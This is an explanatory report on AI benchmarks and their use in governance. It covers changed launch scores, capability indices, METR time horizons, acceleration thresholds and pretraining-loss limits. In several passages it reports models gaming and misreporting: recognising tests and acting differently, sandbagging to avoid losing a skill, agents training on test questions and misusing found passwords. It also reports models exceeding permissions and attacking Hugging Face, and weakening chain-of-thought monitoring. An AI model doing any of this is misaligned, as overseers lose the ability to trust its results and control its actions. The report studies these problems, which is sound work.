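OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that announced the model on 3 September 2026, put the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in its opening paragraphs. Forlini compared archived copies of the post and found that several other scores had changed within hours:

| Score | First version | Later that day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
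| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hacking test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath's hardest tier | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath's hardest tier | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model states false things as facts. The first version put Astra's rate at about a third of Sol's, but for a few hours it appeared to be less than a quarter.

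All the FrontierMath scores, including Astra's unchanged 97.6%, fit a test with 41 problems. Fable 5.1 would then have solved 36 problems at first, then 32, then 34. The ten-point drop would be a difference of four problems, though a reader might take it to mean that the model had become much worse at mathematics.

OpenAI told Forlini that most test scores vary by a few percentage points from run to run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. It was considering restoring Sol's hacking score to 5.5%, because the higher figure came from a reasoning setting that customers could not buy. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that such changes are common just before a launch, while developers are still deciding on the model's final version and settings. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more critical.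 They described how developers rerun tests under different conditions to get the highest score, a practice known as "benchmaxxing", and complained that OpenAI's technical report did not give the number of questions in its hallucination test.

The changes do not prove that OpenAI set out to inflate Astra's scores. OpenAI reversed the most flattering change, and two Anthropic models gained points on a medical test. But OpenAI states in its post that it reports the highest score at any reasoning setting, a rule that favours high numbers even if everyone follows it honestly. In a draft that journalists received before the launch, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published score matches the result at high effort, so OpenAI probably just switched to the best of the six results.

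Developers also choose which tests to show. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI selected the graphs in its GPT-6.2 announcement to favour its own models, and that some left out competitors entirely. Independent tests can give different results. TNW reported that Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as the model it replaced and five fewer than Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis then added more private tasks to the index to make it harder to game.

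### Models that recognize a test

A model can affect its own score if it behaves differently when it detects a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. Tests often look artificial because of details such as invented companies or unusually neat moral dilemmas.

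Recognizing a test matters only if the model then acts differently, and researchers have some evidence that it does. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspecting a test, the model misbehaved more often in some of the company's safety tests. OpenAI's November 2026 technical report on GPT-6.2 Astra found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test.

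Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a related problem. In 2024 Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, gave several models multiplication problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when it had reason to do well, but 34% after reading a document which said that a score above 50% would lead developers to remove its skill at arithmetic. Apollo put the document where the model would find it, so the experiment shows that a model can underperform on purpose, but not how often this happens in ordinary tests. Mowshowitz listed sandbagging among the problems to watch for in GPT-6.2 Astra.

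Both behaviours can make a model look safer than it is. A model that recognizes a test of conduct may behave better than usual, and one that sandbags on a test of dangerous skills will seem less capable. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra described a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. OpenAI built the test after its models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Sol went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement if Astra would act the same way outside the test. A perfect result can also be due to chance, since a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would get through 100 independent trials without a failure about one time in twenty.

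An AI model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, even if nobody at the company wants to cheat. When Chinese firms relabelled office costs as research, an auditor could still find the original invoices, but no comparable record shows how a model would have behaved unobserved. Testers can make tests more realistic or compare the results with records of real use, but rare and dangerous behaviour seldom appears in those records before the harm is done.

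### Where scores enter governance

The European Commission uses benchmark scores to help decide whether a model below the EU's compute threshold poses a systemic risk. An annex to the AI Act lists these scores among the criteria, along with the model's size, training data, compute, access to tools and number of users.

This gives developers a reason to report high scores in advertisements and low ones when contesting the EU's presumption of systemic risk. With results like those for Gemini 4 Argon, a company could quote 97.5% to customers and 49.8% to the Commission, and both would be true. There is no sign that Google has done this. To prevent it, the Commission would need to ask for the test setup along with the score.

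Developers also use tests to apply their own safety policies. OpenAI, for example, defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability, requires stronger safeguards at each, and uses test results to help decide which level a model has reached. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. A perfect score is good evidence that a model can do everything in the test, but it doesn't measure how much further the model's abilities go. Officials who want to rule out a higher danger level need a harder test.

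Buyers face a similar problem. A government office that required at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would accept GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon if it counted scores from their adapted setups, but would reject every leading model if it counted only scores from the standard one. It would also have to check that staff could use the same setup at work. Benchmark scores help companies win customers and recruit engineers, as Forlini notes, so developers have commercial reasons to publish the higher score even when no regulation depends on it.

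### What safety benchmarks leave unmeasured

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks that appeared between 2018 and 2026. Of these, 165 cover only English, so a model could pass all 165 and still give dangerous answers in Swahili. The code repositories for 137 had gone stale, so their maintainers are less likely to correct mistakes or replace leaked questions. Only seven benchmarks were popular enough to serve as common reference points.

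The scores are also hard to compare because the same name can refer to different things. A "safety score" can measure whether a model protects confidential information, whether it gives safe advice to a particular user, or whether it follows medical ethics. Some tests count refusals of harmful requests, where a high rate is good, and others count refusals of harmless ones, where a high rate is bad. Solanke did not count how often this happens, but the examples show that an official cannot compare two models' safety scores without reading how each test works.

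Combining two results can also hide a failure. A model can score perfectly on keeping secrets by refusing every request, or on helpfulness by answering every one. The NESSiE benchmark therefore gives credit only when a model withholds forbidden information in one case and provides permitted information in a matching one. A model that scores 90% on each separately could pass both in as few as 80% of the pairs.

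Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, are also vulnerable to cheating. PostTrainBench, which asks agents to improve another model with limited compute, found that some agents trained on the test questions, downloaded models that someone else had already improved, or misused passwords they had found. Checks for cheating had to become part of the benchmark. Even a careful safety test can produce results that differ from people's experience of a model. In a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on alignment, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz, who reported the result, nevertheless considered the model "pretty misaligned" after reviewing how it behaved for users.

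Better tests need people who can write questions that the best models fail and who know the correct answers. Esposito and Zhang argue that such people are scarce and that the cost of a good question rises faster and faster as models improve. They support this with pay data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts to AI developers and benefits from demand for their work. Their formal model assumes the rising cost, so it shows what would follow from scarcity but does not prove that scarcity exists. AI may help write hard questions, but someone still has to check the answers.

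They also expect private companies to spend too little on benchmarks because most of the benefit goes to other people. If a test is worth $10 million to society and its maker can earn only a fifth of that, the maker will spend at most $2 million on it. The shortfall is probably worst for tests that few customers would pay for, such as a test of whether a model gives safe medical advice in a language spoken mainly in poor countries.

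## Capability curves as forecasts and as triggers

Most benchmarks stop separating the best models within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single test can track AI progress for long. Policymakers who want to know how fast AI is improving mostly look at two curves that avoid this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from different benchmarks on one scale, and the time horizon from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, rates tasks by how long they take people. Both began as research tools, but AI companies have since promised to act when the kind of progress these curves measure speeds up.

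### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models often take different tests, which makes their scores hard to compare. Examiners have the same problem with students who sit exams of different difficulty, and they solve it with a statistical method called item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it to AI by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

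1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))),

where e is about 2.718 and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose the slope a is 0.2 for two benchmarks and the easier one has a difficulty of 145. Model A scores 27% on it, which puts A five points below the benchmark, at 140. Model B scores 73%, which puts it at 150. B scores 12% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark must be ten points above B, at 160. Model C, tested only on the harder benchmark, scores 50%, so it is also at 160. C is therefore 20 points ahead of A, although they were not tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from many models and benchmarks, and gives a range for each result.

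The index's scale is a convention that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The same index value corresponds to very different scores on different tests. A version of GPT-5 mini with an index of 142 scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

The ranges matter when scores are close. In Epoch AI's figures from late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 154 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 152, but their plausible ranges overlapped, at 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 149.0 to 157.0 for GPT-5.2. The scores were enough to place both models far ahead of those of 2024, but not to determine which was better.

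### METR's time horizon

METR takes its measure of difficulty from people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do more than a hundred tasks, and rates each task by the average time of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of the human time in place of the benchmark's difficulty:

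chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H / T))).

T is the time a task takes people, b is the steepness of the curve and H is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. Taking the logarithm means that each doubling of task length counts as an equal step. For a model with a horizon of four hours and b equal to 1, the curve gives:

| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
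|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 73% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 27% |
| 16 hours | 12% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about an hour and a half, so a manager who needs reliable work would read a much shorter horizon from it.

The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, though people often take it for the length of time the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so a task that takes them two hours might take an employee who knows the project much less. METR also found that models do considerably worse when people judge the whole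 piece of work than when an automatic check scores it.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the times measured for human experts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between experts would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 16 hours could be anywhere from 7 to 37. The growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless METR hired stronger experts for the harder tasks, which the public data cannot rule out.

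### When the tasks run out

METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test, that the test had few very long tasks, and that METR had often estimated rather than measured how long those took humans.

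In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55. It also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The calculation becomes unreliable there because the 50% mark lies beyond the longest tasks. If a model succeeds at 80% of the 16-hour tasks and those are the longest available, the horizon depends on how steeply the curve falls afterwards. With a slope b of 1 it is 42 hours, and with a slope of 0.5 it is 109. An official using a 40-hour threshold could not have ruled out that either Claude model had crossed it.

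METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week and that the horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months. But METR's account of this work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also concluded that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that human comparisons take so long. Timing three experts on each of 50 week-long tasks would take 6,000 hours, about three years of work for one person.

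Work that has no checkable answer is also hard to grade. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evidence that progress has sped up has the same limit. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can therefore easily use reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on a test that gave models no outside tools, although it had little early data for that test.

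### Whether the steps are equal

The ECI rises in nearly a straight line, while the time horizon rises ever more steeply. A minister shown the first curve might expect steady improvement, and one shown the second might expect an explosion. Sceptics argue that the curves show largely the same trend on different vertical scales, and that neither scale measures capability in equal steps.

Suppose the ECI rises by 15 points a year and the time horizon doubles every four months. Five index points then correspond to one doubling, and anyone can convert either curve into the other. Progress is steady in index points, but a horizon that starts at 5 hours grows by 35 hours in the first year and 280 in the second, so progress seems to become eight times as fast although the underlying results are the same. Someone measuring in hours could also say that the rise from 5 for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6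 was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. The data don't determine whether hours, doublings or index points are the correct unit. Similarly, raising a school exam score by ten marks may take a student a week of work near the middle of the scale and a year near the top.

The distances between models on the ECI depend on the assumption that the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models somewhat differently. Benchmark makers also write tests to separate the models of their own time, so the index could keep climbing even if capability were levelling off and newer tests were picking up smaller and smaller differences. The index can correct for this only if the assumed shape of the curve is right.

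Unequal steps on a capability scale damage some uses of the curves much more than others. Rankings are hardly affected, because stretching a scale does not change the order of the models on it. A trigger at a fixed level, such as a time horizon of 40 hours, still works for the same reason. Forecasts of when models will reach a level also work without equal steps, as long as the pattern continues, and the doubling of the time horizon has been a useful pattern regardless of what an hour on the scale means. By Goodhart's law, that pattern might become less dependable once rules are based on it.

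Statements about speed depend most on the scale, because "twice as fast" means that a developer gained twice as much in the same time, which assumes that gains at the top of the scale are the same size as earlier ones. Epoch AI found a 90% speed-up on the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% speed-up on METR's time horizon that October. Epoch AI considers the two results consistent, and both do show acceleration, but a law that took effect at a 50% acceleration would have applied under the ECI and not under METR's measure. The agreement may also be weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems, since both curves rely heavily on tasks that developers had begun to train for.

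A smooth change of scale cannot produce a sudden bend, however. If a line that has been straight for two years turns upwards within a few months, either the models or the tests have changed, and researchers can investigate which. The bend is evidence of acceleration even if its exact size depends partly on convention. A rule that names the index, the baseline years and the method of calculation can give "twice as fast" a definite meaning, much as 3% of GDP has one. Nothing guarantees, though, that danger begins at twice the baseline rate and not at 1.6 times.

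### Forecasts that were too slow

In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (likely range 15 to 40). Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. By November, METR put recent models at about a working week, the top of Cotra's range, with more than a month left in the year. The comparison is inexact because METR used new tasks, but in March Cotra had already called the forecast much too conservative.

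Cotra's forecast was too low because it relied on the wrong stretch of the curve. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon had doubled about every seven months, a rate that would turn 5 hours into 18 over the 13 months to the end of 2026. Doubling every four months would turn 5 hours into 48. Recent data already hinted at the faster rate, but Cotra raised the median only slightly in response. Others also expected slower progress than occurred. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration.

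Extrapolating from a single jump erred in the other direction, by overestimating progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article on Claude Mythos Preview, converted the model's gain on Anthropic's version of the ECI into a horizon of 87 hours, well above METR's interval. The article calculated that the horizon would exceed 11,000 hours by the end of 2026 if it then doubled every month. Its author thought this unlikely, and the horizon METR reported in November was far shorter, at one working week. The next Claude model, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend.

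### Thresholds for AI that speeds up research

Companies worry about acceleration because AI that improves AI could shorten the time people have to notice a danger and respond, so they have written thresholds that depend on the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions in Anthropic's safety policy. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI doing the research and not to more compute.

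In April 2025 OpenAI set its highest danger level for self-improvement much further away, at a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a trigger of this kind with exact numbers, five times the normal pace for three months. If the normal pace is 15 ECI points a year, three months at five times that pace would add about 19 points, nearly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A company that progressed at four times the normal pace could continue indefinitely without meeting the condition.

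Anterola and colleagues want one minimum threshold for all companies, because companies now rely on private tests and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has crossed a line. They propose choosing a measure of progress, establishing its normal trend, and checking whether a new model breaks it. A regulator could do this with the ECI, for example, by requiring an outside review whenever a developer gained more than a stated number of points in six months. The rule would have to name reference models as well as points, because Epoch AI has already renumbered the scale once.

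Such a rule would be slow to take effect. If a developer's pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, the extra gain after two months is 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error of a single model's score. After six months the extra gain is 7.5 points and fairly clear, but by then the developer has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. Revisions add to the delay. METR changed its task suite in January 2026 and corrected a mistake in its analysis in March, and both changes altered published horizons. However, METR (2026) found estimates from the new suite mostly stayed within the old margins of error.

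Companies have tried to get earlier warning by asking staff how much AI helps them. In Anthropic's informal poll on Mythos Preview, 130 employees estimated an average productivity gain of about fourfold. Converting that gain into a rate of overall progress requires a model of how research works. Anthropic estimated that its overall progress would double only if the gain were about ten times larger, while Greenblatt thought a fourfold gain already implied progress 1.75 times as fast.

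Cotra calculates such an estimate from the sources of AI progress. Progress comes from compute as well as better algorithms, so for it to double, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff now informally report a gain of about 12, which would be enough by Cotra's estimate but far too little by Anthropic's earlier one. Earlier surveys were weak evidence for other reasons too. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small and that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

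### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR staff study its research from the inside. Over eleven weeks they held about fifteen interviews and examined test results for unreleased models, compute figures and records of how employees used AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the main result, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

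The public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to public benchmarks less than its rivals do.

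Anthropic could redact anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss, and notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore examine the 1.9 figure but not METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI.

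Other explanations also fit the visible data. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the graph and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one, fits quite well. The LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI's scores began rising twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have made the same change later. If so, the pace at the frontier has doubled only once. This explanation fits the 1.4 for all developers and METR's view that causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration of late 2025, but it would not explain why METR credited AI with most of the current speed-up after seeing the hidden evidence.

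A regulator who tracked only released models would have had weaker evidence of the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The internal models make that conclusion harder to defend.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's estimates had been close to the threshold for months. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called it plausible that it had already passed that level. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk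 Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, but the public wording gave readers the impression of a comfortable margin. Anthropic had a reason to estimate low, because crossing the threshold would bring commitments and unwelcome attention, and a reason to estimate high, because a company about to sell shares might gain from a reputation for speed. No public evidence shows that either motive affected the estimate.

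In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it had relied on its expectations for future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

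The policy allows this because either observed or expected progress is enough to meet the threshold. Waiting for measurement would have meant months of faster progress before the threshold was met, and the pace had already surprised forecasters. But an expectation is even harder to check than a redacted measurement. A less cautious company with the same data could have expected slower progress, cited the figure of 1.4 for all developers, and declared that it was still below the threshold.

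## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit on AI development

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to development, based partly on pretraining loss, which is a pretrained model's average error in predicting unseen text. Developers have long used this figure to guide their own research, for which they need it to be accurate. Under a limit, however, a developer close to the threshold would benefit if its loss looked higher than it was, because a lower loss means better prediction.

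### How to calculate the loss

Models read and write text in tokens, and before each token a model gives a probability to everything that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the calculation. For each token in a test text, the tester takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, takes its natural logarithm and changes the sign. The loss is the average of these numbers:

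loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A correct token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and adds a lot if the model gave it a very low probability. Researchers also call the average loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of that average.

Suppose a text begins "The lift is" and continues "out of order":

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
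|---|---|---|
| out | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| order | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| **Sum** | | **2.303** |

The loss is 2.303 / 3 = 0.768. Now suppose another developer's software cuts "order" into two tokens, "or" and "der". Its model gives "or" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "der" a probability of 1. The sum is still 2.303, but the tester divides it by four, so the loss falls to 0.576 even though both models predicted the phrase equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models a score of 0.192, because the phrase has 12 characters however the software cuts it.

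### OpenAI's curve and Pachocki's limits

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most modern AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If so, prediction quality is the natural measure of progress. To start a comparison between companies, he published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, although this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

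OpenAI has privately tracked pretraining loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onward, it has tested models on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. By the time the loss fell to about 0.76, a probability of about 47%, OpenAI's models had begun to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when the loss falls to 0.68 to 0.70, a probability of about 50%, but wrote that he doesn't know what they will be.

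He therefore proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing this reasoning, so that training gives the models no direct reason to hide a bad plan. Staff and other models can then read it for warning signs.

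In his September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explained that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. A falling pretraining loss would therefore mean both more capable models and less visible reasoning. The other causes he gave were that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise, and that models are getting better at controlling what they write.

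Loss has some advantages over training compute as the basis for a limit. If one developer reaches a loss of 0.76 with 10^26 operations and another uses better methods to reach the same loss with 2 × 10^25, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations would cover only the first. A loss limit would treat them alike, without anyone having to estimate each company's algorithmic efficiency. Prediction also stays difficult for longer than a benchmark does, and Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful as a measure while many benchmarks became obsolete. A developer can check the loss repeatedly during training and stop before it crosses the limit.

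### How steep the curve is

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's data. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a bend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The researchers left an unreleased internal model out of the calculation.

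The difference between the two rates matters for anyone setting a limit, because OpenAI would need 2.7 years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one. But the faster rate is based on only the handful of models released in 2026, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test data, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

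The flat part of the curve also partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to sell. Mowshowitz observed that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the company improved its models through reinforcement learning and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 more than a year later. OpenAI could evidently train a model with a much lower loss well before the bend. A curve of the best pretrained model it could make at each date would probably be smoother.

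The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the bend may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tests on code, and developers have put more emphasis on code in recent training, so the models might have improved much more at predicting code than at predicting anything else. Another possible cause is that OpenAI changed the set of tokens its models cut text into between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If the new set needs fewer tokens for the same code, the switch would have raised the loss per token and hidden some progress in the flat years.

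Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested Ord's first worry on 19 publicly downloadable models. He measured their loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, and the results agreed closely. This makes the worry less serious, though it can't rule out an unusual emphasis on code at OpenAI, whose models were not in the test. Mowshowitz also doubts that the bend is an artefact. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effects of larger training runs from those of better methods.

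### What a shared test and an auditor could settle

Several objections to the limit concern how developers measure loss today. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan, of Anthropic, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Loss falls over time in both companies' curves, but each company tests on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at one means something different from 0.8 at the other, and only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

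Differences in how developers split text into tokens add to the problem. David Manheim, who helped write the classification of Goodhart failures, explained on LessWrong in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look much closer to any limit. If a developer with a loss of 0.76 cut the same text into 10% more tokens and predicted it equally well, its loss would be 0.69, inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. With 10% fewer tokens, its loss would be 0.84, which would hide half a year of progress at the 2026 pace.

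Three OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right about the adjustment, since a tester can calculate the loss per character, and Ivanov used a version that does not depend on tokens. But Manheim's complaint was that a company that wants a common rule should itself explain why the rule needs correcting to be fair.

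A common test text would deal with the differences between private codebases. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thought in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a reasonable third party could produce one fairly easily. The tester would have to replace the text regularly, because a developer could train on it once it leaked, as has happened with many benchmarks. Ivanov avoided leaks by using only text newer than the training data of all the models he tested. New text may be easier or harder to predict than the old, so the tester would also have to measure some older models again each time. Developers would have to let the tester run their models before any reinforcement learning.

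A test alone is not enough to guard against deliberate manipulation. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Kaplan's argument that a company can, at almost no cost, arrange its training or its test format so that the loss gets worse but the model does not. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing Z. Its loss would then be infinite, because loss is calculated from the logarithm of that probability.

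A developer could also raise the loss in a less noticeable way. Suppose that a certain kind of token makes up 1% of the test text and that a model gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.5. If the developer trained the model to give them a probability of one in a million instead, each would add 13.8 to the sum instead of 0.7. The average loss would rise by about 0.13, which is equal to ten months of progress at the 2026 pace. Users would hardly notice if they never needed those tokens.

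Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, then briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. In the example, this training would quickly restore the missing tokens, and the loss would drop back. They think auditors could often detect such tricks but might struggle to decide what counts as a trick. Some developers train models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps in the middle of a text. Either method might raise the loss, but developers may have good technical reasons for using it. Even an auditor who knew exactly what a developer had done would need a rule for whether it was allowed, just as tax inspectors need rules for what counts as research spending.

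Pachocki's November proposal did not name anyone to do this work. In September he had suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety requirements. Kaplan wants independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies. The Rupture Brief adds that Kaplan thought scrutiny from regulators might discourage developers from manipulating the loss.

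### Progress that the loss cannot register

Even an honest and perfectly comparable loss would leave out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, but considers it incomplete as a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning. He set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news page, gives these figures:

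| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

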